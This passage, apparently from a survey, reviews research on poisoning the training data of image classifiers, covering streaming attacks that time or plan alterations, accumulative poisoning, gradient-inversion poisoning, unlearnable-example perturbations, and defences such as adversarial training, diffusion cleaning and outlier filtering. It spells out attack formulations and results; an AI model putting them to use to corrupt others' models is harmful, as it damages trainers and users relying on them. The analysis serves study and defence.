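$$E(w_T) \quad\text{(semi-online)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} E(w_t) \quad\text{(fully-online)}$$

The attacker knows the whole stream, the training algorithm, its settings and any defence. Each feature of an altered item may take any value between −1 and 1, with no limit like 8/255 on how far it can move from its original value, but the number of altered items is limited. With 400 items and 40 changes, there are about 10⁵⁵ ways to choose which items to alter, far too many to try.

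Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts. The incremental attack repeatedly adjusts the item with the largest gradient. The interval attack looks for the best run of K consecutive items to alter. Teach-and-reinforce uses part of the budget on the first items, to teach the model something false, and spreads the rest evenly over the stream so that later data doesn't undo the effect. All three adjust the items by gradient steps. Raising the error directly can leave the search stuck at a classifier that always gives the same answer, so the attacker instead steers the model towards fitting a validation set with every label reversed.

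They tested linear classifiers on streams of 400 items, with three schedules for the step size. The table shows where the incremental and interval attacks made most of their changes. Its second column applies the formula above to the step sizes used for MNIST digits, assuming a curvature of 1 for illustration.

| Step size at step t | Effect of the first item on the final model, relative to the last item | Positions attacked, semi-online | Positions attacked, fully-online |
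|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.005 | 0.14 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay, 0.1/√t | 0.45 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay, 0.25/t | 97 | Start | Start |

The rough calculation agrees with the experiments. With constant or slowly shrinking steps, the influence of early data gradually fades, so an attacker who cares only about the final model waits until the end. When the steps shrink quickly, the first few items largely determine the model. In the fully-online setting, changing early data also helps the attacker because it affects nearly every model whose errors count.

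The best of these attacks did more damage than either flipping labels or an attack that ignored the order of the data. The learner with fast decay was the most vulnerable, and the final model was easier to damage than the whole sequence of models. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that in both cases the outcome depends heavily on a few items. However, to save the changes for the end, an attacker must know when the stream will end, and a contributor to someone else's model usually doesn't.

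### Planning without knowing what comes next

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard remove that advantage and treat the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle on an unfamiliar road. The state at step t is the current model together with the item that has just arrived, (θ_t, z_t). The action is the altered item a_t that the attacker passes on in its place. Each step has a running cost:

$$g(\theta_t,z_t,a_t) = \lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t)$$

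The first term is large while the model is far from what the attacker wants, the second grows with the size of the alteration, and λ balances the two. This form covers both availability poisoning, where the first term can shrink as the model moves away from a good one, and targeted poisoning, where it can be the loss on one chosen example with a false label. The attacker minimises the expected total of γᵗg over all future steps, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later steps count less.

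To compute that expectation, the attacker would need the distribution P that produces the items. Zhang and colleagues have the attacker estimate it and plan again at every step:

1. Add the new item to the record of everything seen so far, which serves as the estimate of P.
2. Draw imaginary future items from the record, and find the best sequence of alterations for the next h steps.
3. Carry out only the first alteration, observe the new model, and return to step 1.

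In a small test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters at −1 and +1, while the attacker tried to move them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total loss was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker who minimised only the current step's loss. The planning attacker reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew the entire stream in advance. The greedy attacker never made a change large enough to move the model far. The planning attacker accepted high losses at the start to drive the model to its target, then held it there with small alterations.

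The paper also bounds the price of not knowing P. Let d be the total absolute difference between the estimated and true distributions, and C_max the highest possible running cost of one step. If the attacker uses the plan that would be best for the estimated distribution, its expected cost exceeds that of the truly best plan by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

When the items come from a finite set, d shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items the attacker has observed, so four times as many observations halve the bound. Sampling noise in an estimated gradient shrinks at the same rate.

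But the bound is too loose to explain the experiments. They use γ = 0.99, which makes the bound 9,900 C_max d. No plan's total cost can exceed C_max/(1−γ), or 100 C_max, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.01. If the stream draws on 1,000 distinct items, the paper's finite-sample formula requires about 14 million observations to guarantee a d that small with 95 per cent confidence. In tests on real data, the attacker started with 1,000 observed items and still matched the clairvoyant attacker on seven of ten tasks.

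On the other three tasks, Zhang and colleagues' 24-hour limit on computation meant that the attacker could plan only 20 steps ahead instead of 80, and the attack was weaker. That limit allows almost five minutes for each of the 300 alterations, against models with at most 30 input features. A second method spent the 24 hours learning a general policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and then needed no further planning. It outperformed the planner on those three tasks. Both methods assume that P never changes, but the pictures people upload do change over time.

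### Preparing the model for one damaging batch

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) considers a trainer who monitors accuracy and stops training if it falls noticeably. A greedy attacker lowers accuracy a little at each step, which gives the trainer time to react. The paper's attacker instead spends many steps making the model fragile while keeping its accuracy almost normal, then causes a drop in accuracy in a single step.

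For a learner with step size β, training on a batch S_T changes the loss on clean validation data by approximately

$$-\beta\,\big\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta_T),\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_T;\theta_T)\big\rangle$$

The two gradients normally point in similar directions, so the inner product is positive and the loss falls. An ordinary attacker tries to make the inner product negative by altering S_T. Pang and colleagues also change θ_T, by altering earlier batches. They adjust each one so that its gradient approximates the sum of the unaltered batch's gradient, which preserves accuracy, and the gradient of the inner product, which drives the inner product down. A final batch that would otherwise have improved the model slightly can then damage it, even if nobody has altered that batch.

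Their main result comes from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After 1,000 steps of preparation the model was still 82.09 per cent accurate, but a single update on a clean batch reduced that to 27.66 per cent. The experiment simulated federated learning, in which participants send gradients to the trainer. The attacker altered the gradients directly, subject to a limit on their length, rather than altering any pictures.

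The effect was much smaller with altered pictures. The table shows the percentage-point fall in accuracy from a single update when the attacker altered every picture, both during the preparation and in the final batch.

| Perturbation bound | Altered final batch alone | After preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.27 | 5.26 |
| 16/255 | 2.53 | 8.92 |
| 25.5/255 | 2.86 | 11.04 |

The preparation roughly quadrupled the damage, but the model still classified at least 70 per cent of the pictures correctly. Pang and colleagues report somewhat larger falls in accuracy, of up to 11.99 points, when they also raised the optimiser's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1, which a poisoner who controls only data could not do.

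Altering 10 per cent of each batch produced a fall of 6.23 points, about half the 12.03 points from altering all of it. The attacker therefore doesn't need to control the entire stream, but does need the current parameters at every step. The attacker also designs the preparation around a particular final batch, so they must either know that batch in advance or supply it. The measurements stop after one damaging update, so they don't show how quickly clean data would repair the model.

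### Reproducing a harmful gradient at every step

Participants who send gradients can send any vector, but those who send pictures are limited to gradients that some picture can produce. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi compare the two kinds of attack with equal access to the model. At every training step, the attacker sees the current weights, knows the update rule, and adds new poisoned pictures to the batch. The attacker does not see the clean pictures in that batch, so it estimates their gradient from an auxiliary dataset of similar pictures. It uses the estimate to compute a harmful gradient, then searches for pictures that reproduce that gradient as closely as possible.

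The experiments use three harmful gradients. The first makes the average gradient of the whole batch point backwards, so that training undoes earlier progress. The second makes that average perpendicular to the clean gradient, so that training stalls. The third, which earlier researchers named "Little is Enough", takes the average clean gradient and shifts every entry by a multiple of that entry's usual spread between pictures.

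A short calculation shows why a small share of pictures has difficulty reversing the average. Let p be the poisoned share of the batch, g the average clean gradient and g_p the average poisoned one. To make the batch average equal −κg for some positive κ, the attacker needs

$$(1-p)\,g + p\,g_p = -\kappa g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g_p = -\frac{1-p+\kappa}{p}\,g$$

With p = 0.01, the poisoned gradient must be more than 99 times as long as the clean one. Stalling training requires a backward component 99 times as long as the clean gradient. An attacker who sends gradients can multiply the vector by 99, but for an attacker who sends pictures, there may be no picture that produces such a large gradient.

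The CIFAR-10 results fit this. At 1 per cent poisoned data, pictures designed to reverse or stall training slowed it only slightly. "Little is Enough" was far more harmful. When the trainer used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the basic update rule applied to random batches) and averaged the gradients, three of four runs diverged, meaning the parameters ran out of control and the network became useless.

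The attack never reduced the network's accuracy to chance when training used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The table gives the best validation accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the epoch in which the network reached it.

| Poisoned share | Reversing | Stalling | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1 (4) | 67.1 (4) | 67.1 (4) |
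| 1% | 66.4 (5) | 66.4 (5) | 66.3 (6) |
| 5% | 66.5 (7) | 65.3 (7) | 66.3 (7) |
| 10% | 63.6 (19) | 63.9 (14) | 65.7 (10) |
| 20% | 61.2 (34) | 62.5 (17) | 62.1 (22) |

With an attacker share of 20 per cent, the network lost only about 5 or 6 points of accuracy but took between four and nine times as long to reach its best result. For a trainer with large computing bills, the delay could matter more than the lost accuracy. The protection comes from combining Adam with the requirement to send pictures. When attackers could send harmful gradients directly, a share of 1 per cent was enough to reduce a model trained with Adam to chance accuracy.

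The attacker also had more freedom than a photo contributor would have. In the main experiments, a poisoned picture could have any valid pixel values and any label, and did not need to resemble a photograph. The attack became weaker when Bouaziz and colleagues allowed only small changes to real pictures. The network was small, with 1.6 million parameters, and was only 67 per cent accurate even on clean data. A small vision transformer, a different type of network, was also vulnerable, but only when a larger share of the data was poisoned.

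How much auxiliary data the attacker needs is uncertain. In the 2024 preprint, Bouaziz and colleagues say that the size of the auxiliary dataset seems to matter little once it is large enough, but they give no figures. They leave this out of the journal version and instead call for experiments in which the auxiliary pictures come from a different distribution, or in which the attacker has none.

The remark is plausible, since adding samples improves an estimated gradient less and less. Unlike a poisoner who computes one target gradient and keeps it, this attacker also draws a new auxiliary batch at each step, so some of the sampling errors cancel over the course of training. New batches would not remove the bias from an auxiliary dataset of the wrong kind of pictures.

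### How much the access is worth

According to Lu, Kamath and Yu, existing attacks that add a small amount of data to lower a model's general accuracy are relatively ineffective against modern architectures. The three runs that diverged at 1 per cent show how much more an attacker can do by seeing the weights and responding at every step. Fowl and colleagues had already pushed accuracy below chance by altering every training picture, so Bouaziz and colleagues were too broad in claiming the first attack of this kind to make a neural network useless. However, the earlier methods had to alter almost all the training data.

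Few contributors have such access, and the journal version calls the set-up "an impractical threat model for now". A participant in federated learning does receive the current model, but normally sends back gradients or model updates, so it could use the stronger gradient attacks without searching for pictures. A photo platform could train a surrogate on its own uploads and hope that it changes during training in a similar way to the scraper's model, but Bouaziz and colleagues leave surrogate attacks to future work.

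The control formulation still applies to a scraper who updates a model once a month, if a whole month's training counts as one step. Timing then matters less to a contributor who takes part every month. Suppose one month of poisoned uploads shifts the model, and each later month of training removes 30 per cent of the remaining shift. After six later months, only 12 per cent of the original shift is left. But if the contributor adds an equal shift every month, the total levels off at 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times the effect of a single month. If the trainer instead retrains from scratch each month on everything collected so far, the effect of earlier poison doesn't fade, and the damage again depends on coverage.

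## Countermeasures chosen after the data have been released

A contributor has to choose a perturbation before a picture goes online and cannot change the copy a scraper takes. The trainer can keep that copy for years and choose a training method later. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this asymmetry means poisoning cannot protect users from face recognition.

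### The trainer moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game played in rounds. In each round, users perturb their new photographs with the best method they have, and the trainer adds these to everything collected earlier. Suppose that in round 10 the trainer finds a training method that resists the perturbations from rounds 1 to 6. The trainer can then use only the photographs from those six rounds. A better perturbation in round 11 does not protect photographs the trainer already has. This works as long as old photographs stay useful, and a system trained on photographs of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A perturbation therefore has to defeat every training method invented while the photographs remain useful.

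The experiments used Fawkes and LowKey, two public tools for altering one's own photographs. The face-recognition system matched vectors from a fixed network, so the tools shifted the vectors of a user's reference photographs rather than damaging the network as availability poisoning does. The argument about timing still applies to any fixed perturbation. Each run altered all the reference photographs of one of 530 celebrities. Against a standard network, the tools raised the error rate on that person's clean photographs from 8 per cent to between 55 and 77 per cent.

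A trainer who knows about the tools can adapt to them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran photographs of half the celebrities through each tool and fine-tuned the network to recognise a person from either the original or the altered version. The network's error rate was then no higher for protected users than for anyone else.

A trainer who knows nothing about the tools can wait for better networks. The updated version of Fawkes produced a 100 per cent error rate on the network it targeted, but failed against a newer one, MagFace, and against a CLIP model fine-tuned on faces. LowKey defeated MagFace but not CLIP. When a user altered half their photographs with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the error rate on the targeted network was only 6 per cent. A platform that improves its perturbations over time could have the same problem with its older uploads.

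This evidence supports the argument about waiting less strongly than it first appears. MagFace was published in March 2021, a month before the version of Fawkes that failed against it, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The failures show that a perturbation may not work on an unfamiliar network even on the day it is released. In an ImageNet experiment that tests the effect of time more directly, perturbations crafted on four networks available by 2015 fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. However, these perturbations altered test images, not training data.

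A protector can reply that even a delay is useful. A company that wants a year's lead over a competitor may not mind if its old pictures become usable later, but someone hiding their face from a stalker would. Protection might also make training more expensive, though for face recognition the increase may be small. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the most accurate network first and used a robust one only when the first network's confidence was low, which happened for fewer than 2 per cent of clean pictures. On clean pictures, the combination was at least as accurate as the most accurate network alone.

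### Training on the worst nearby picture

For a trainer who builds a classifier from scratch, the standard countermeasure is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer looks for the small change δ that most increases the loss on each picture, and then updates the network on the changed pictures:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\rho} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

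Here Δᵢ is the poisoner's perturbation and ρ is the largest change that the trainer considers. The clean original lies within ε of the altered picture. If ρ is at least ε, one of the changes in the trainer's search is −Δᵢ, which restores the original, so

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\rho} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

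The perturbation has to stay within a limit to be inconspicuous, and the trainer can use the same limit to decide how far to search around each released example. The clean original lies within that range, so a network with a low adversarial loss also fits the clean originals, which the trainer has never seen.

Fowl and colleagues tested adversarial training against class-targeted adversarial poisoning on CIFAR-10. It raised clean test accuracy to 83.01 per cent, compared with 94.56 per cent for ordinary training on clean data. Other defences did much worse. Accuracy was 11.94 per cent with blurring the pictures, 15.86 per cent with mixing pairs of pictures, and 24.61 per cent with differentially private training, which limits the length of each picture's gradient and adds noise.

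Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, so the poison may not account for the whole gap of 11.5 points. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) separates the two effects. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with all perturbations bounded by 8/255. The last column shows the paper's own method.

| Trainer's ρ | Clean data | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning | Robust noise |
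|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 48.16 |

Adversarial poisoning loses nearly all its effect at ρ = 1/255, where the trainer's result is only 2.5 points below ordinary training on clean data. Error-minimising noise still works at that value but fails at 3/255. Both values are well below the bound of 8/255, so in practice the trainer needs a smaller ρ than the inequality requires.

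Adversarial training reduces accuracy more on larger problems. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet falls from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent with adversarial training. The method is also slower than ordinary training. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023), Dang, Hu and colleagues report that it took 5.27 hours on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 0.76 hours for ordinary training.

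### Perturbations that anticipate adversarial training

Fu and colleagues designed their robust noise for a trainer who uses adversarial training. They extend error-minimising noise with a third optimisation:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\rho_s} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The poisoner looks for a perturbation that keeps the loss low even after the trainer's worst change. The simulated trainer's limit, ρₛ, has to be smaller than ε, because otherwise the inner maximisation could undo the perturbation. The poisoner also averages over random crops and flips. This averaging reduced the accuracy of a network trained adversarially at ρ = 4/255 from 89.41 per cent, which amounts to no protection, to 48.16 per cent.

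This extra protection makes the robust noise less effective against ordinary training, where it leaves 27.09 per cent accuracy, about twice as much as plain error-minimising noise. The robust noise also failed against an adversarially trained DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.27 per cent on clean data.

When only part of the data is altered, the value of the altered images depends on the trainer's choice of ρ. With 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 altered and ρ = 2/255, adding the altered images to the clean ones did not improve accuracy, which went from 83.37 to 82.98 per cent. At ρ = 4/255, adding them raised accuracy from 79.41 to 88.09 per cent, which is 86 per cent of the gain that clean images would have brought. The trainer can try several values of ρ and keep the best, but the poisoner must fix ε and ρₛ before release.

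### Cleaning the pictures or steering the training

A trainer may not need adversarial training. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that converting the pictures to greyscale restored accuracy to 92.8 per cent against the robust noise, but only to 82.5 per cent against linearly separable noise. The trainer therefore has to find the right transformation for each perturbation. A small clean validation set would be enough to compare several transformations.

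Jiang and colleagues propose a more general method that uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They add enough random noise to each altered picture to mask the perturbation, then use the model to remove the noise while keeping the result close to the altered picture. The trainer can then train on the cleaned pictures as usual. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2 per cent against robust noise and 90.8 per cent against adversarial poisoning, compared with 95.3 per cent for unaltered data.

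The diffusion model needs clean pictures but not their labels, and these pictures can be quite different from the poisoned ones. In the main test, Jiang and colleagues trained it on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, which they also used to measure accuracy, so the result could be too favourable. But training it on CIFAR-100 instead lowered accuracy against error-minimising noise only from 93.1 to 92.1 per cent, and training it only on house numbers still gave 89.3 per cent.

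Dang and colleagues need no clean pictures. They found that a network learns both the picture's content and the perturbation in the first few epochs, then comes to rely on the perturbation. The early layers matter most. A network whose first blocks came from a cleanly trained model learned much more from altered data than one whose last blocks did. Their progressive staged training works as follows:

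1. Train for one epoch, then measure how tightly the network's internal representations cluster by class. Perturbations that act as easy cues produce tight, well-separated clusters unusually early.
2. If the clustering exceeds a threshold, return to the previous checkpoint and add one to a counter τ.
3. Multiply the learning rate of layer i by the factor below, and continue.

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,l-i/(\beta\tau)}}$$

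Here l is the number of layers and β controls how quickly the slowdown spreads. With 20 layers and β = 1/5, the factor reaches one half at layer 4 after the first alarm and at layer 8 after the second, so layers below that point almost stop learning. The full version adds colour changes and a final round of fine-tuning. The table gives Dang and colleagues' measurements of clean test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, averaged over six architectures.

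| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Diffusion cleaning | Staged training, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 21.50 | 78.65 | 81.13 | 88.53 |
| Robust noise | 27.51 | 43.57 | 76.36 | 78.39 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 12.53 | 65.74 | 63.23 | 68.55 |
| Autoregressive | 18.13 | 49.24 | 76.33 | 82.08 |

All three countermeasures recover much of the lost accuracy, but the table doesn't establish which is best. For a ResNet-18 trained on data poisoned with robust noise and then cleaned, Dang and colleagues report 80.78 per cent accuracy and Jiang and colleagues 92.2 per cent. With adversarial training against adversarial poisoning, the published figures for the same model are 73.84, 83.01 and 88.02 per cent. Differences of ten points between countermeasures may therefore come from how they were implemented. Staged training did less well on a 100-class subset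 of ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 reached only 40.54 per cent against error-minimising noise, compared with 80.66 per cent for ordinary training on clean data.

### What a certificate covers

Tests against known countermeasures cannot rule out that a better one will appear later. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, instead look for an upper limit on the accuracy a trainer could reach. They take a surrogate trained on the altered data, add random Gaussian noise to its parameters, and measure the noisy copies' accuracy on clean data.

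Gaussian noise allows a guarantee about nearby networks too. Suppose a share s of the noisy copies exceeds a certain accuracy, and the noise has spread σ. If the surrogate's parameters then move by a distance of at most η, the share exceeding that accuracy is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For s = 1 per cent, the limit is 9 per cent when η equals σ, but 75 per cent when η is three times σ, which guarantees very little. The certificate therefore covers only networks with parameters close to the surrogate's. A scraper with another architecture is outside it, and so, most likely, is one who trains the same architecture from a different random start.

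Wang and colleagues also designed perturbations to lower the certified limit. These reduced it by up to 18.9 per cent on ImageNet compared with earlier methods. For trainers outside the certified region, the paper offers experimental evidence but no guarantee.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

New perturbations continue to defeat particular countermeasures. For example, the FUSE generator of Cai and colleagues (2026) withstands the low-pass filter that weakened earlier noise. But Zhang and colleagues find in their August 2026 survey that researchers still test most protections mainly against trainers who adapt weakly or not at all. Claims of protection most often fail when the trainer knows about the perturbation and targets it.

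The survey also argues that protective perturbations can remain viable, because networks trained by gradient descent still respond to signals too faint for people to notice. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues would agree that someone could craft a new perturbation against CLIP. The disagreement is about how useful that would be, since a new perturbation protects only pictures that nobody has scraped yet. The evidence favours the trainer when data must stay protected for decades, but perturbations may still be useful to a protector who needs only a delay or whose likely scrapers won't bother with countermeasures.

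### Filtering and monitoring a stream

A trainer who updates a model with each new item and then deletes the item loses the advantage of choosing a countermeasure after the attacker has released the poisoned data. If a better countermeasure appears next year, the trainer will have no stored data to apply it to. The trainer has to either detect poisoned items as they arrive or keep the data instead, along with regular checkpoints of the model.

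The trainer can filter items as they arrive. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on clean and altered photographs of 25 people, then tested it on 20 others. Precision and recall were both 99.8 per cent for the altering tools Fawkes and LowKey. The trainer needs some clean pictures and access to the altering tool, but no trusted data from the stream. If the detector wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of clean pictures, then in a stream of 100,000 pictures with 1,000 altered, it would flag about 998 altered pictures and 198 clean ones. Losing 198 clean pictures would hardly affect the trained model's accuracy.

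Filtering discards every altered picture. When a large share of the pictures has been altered, a model trained only on the remaining clean ones is noticeably weaker, so cleaning the altered pictures could be the better choice.

Filtering is harder when the defender doesn't know the tool and has to look for unusual items instead. If a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values typically differ from the class average by 60 on the 0–255 scale, a random perturbation of 8 per value increases its distance from that average by less than 1 per cent. Simple outlier tests would miss such a small change. These tests suit streams where an attacker can replace an item's features entirely, and they need a trusted sample to define what is normal.

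Another option, which requires no trusted data, is to limit how far any item can move the model. In the one-parameter example of online logistic regression, the altered item had a gradient of length 1.46 and moved the parameter by 0.146. Clipping gradients to length 1 would reduce that step to 0.1 and leave the clean item's step of 0.054 unchanged. But clipping also slows learning from clean items that the model predicts badly, such as the first pictures of a new class.

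Monitoring the model requires a trusted validation set, and its size determines how small a fall in accuracy the trainer can detect. Suppose the set has 1,000 pictures, and an update makes 8 per cent of the answers newly wrong and 3 per cent newly right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the damage is obvious. If the figures are 4 and 3 per cent, accuracy falls by only 1 point, with a standard error of 0.8. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 10,000 pictures.

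Accumulative poisoning, the attack by Pang and colleagues that makes a model fragile before damaging it, could pass such a test until the final batch. Undoing only the last update would leave the fragile model in place. A trainer could instead update a temporary copy on a trusted batch and check whether the copy's accuracy collapses. This proposal is an inference from how the attack works, and the check might fail if the attacker had prepared the model for one particular batch. The check would require extra computation but would not reduce accuracy unless a false alarm made the trainer discard useful updates.

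Once the trainer discovers the damage, a small amount of trusted data may repair it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned ResNet-18 on 5 to 10 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures, keeping its parameters close to their poisoned values. Accuracy rose from about 10 to nearly 80 per cent, but Fowl and colleagues had done at least as well by training only on 10 per cent of the data, all of it clean. The repair is useful for a model already in service, but it does not show that the network learned anything from the altered pictures.

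### Do many contributors make detection harder?

The experiments above don't compare detection under gradual and simultaneous release, so what follows is mostly inference. Gradual release gives the trainer clean pictures to compare with altered ones. Pictures from before a tool existed cannot contain its perturbations, and a user who adopts the tool halfway through leaves both clean and altered pictures of the same face. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that training on such a mixture could make a network robust without deliberate effort by the trainer.

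A shared pattern also becomes easier to find as more contributors use it. Suppose every picture in a class carries the same perturbation of 8 per pixel, and pixel values otherwise vary by about 60 between pictures. Averaging 5,000 pictures reduces that variation to 0.85, so the trainer could find the pattern by comparing the result with the average of older, clean pictures. If only 10 per cent of the pictures carried the pattern, it would shrink to 0.8 in the average, about the same as the remaining variation, and the trainer would have to combine evidence from many pixels. Changes in what people photograph could make the pattern even harder to find.

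Contributors could make detection harder by using different perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might stop a trainer from learning to resist one person's perturbations by studying another's. They call designing such a method an open problem, and the method would not stop a trainer who simply waits. Variety can also weaken availability poisoning, as it did when Huang and colleagues mixed two lists of per-class noise. A cue shared by many contributors is easier for the trainer's network to learn, which strengthens the poison, but it is probably also easier for a detector to learn.

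An attacker who needs only a few altered items doesn't face the same trade-off. Spreading them over many accounts would prevent the trainer from combining weak evidence about any one contributor, but it would not help against a detector that can recognise a single altered picture.
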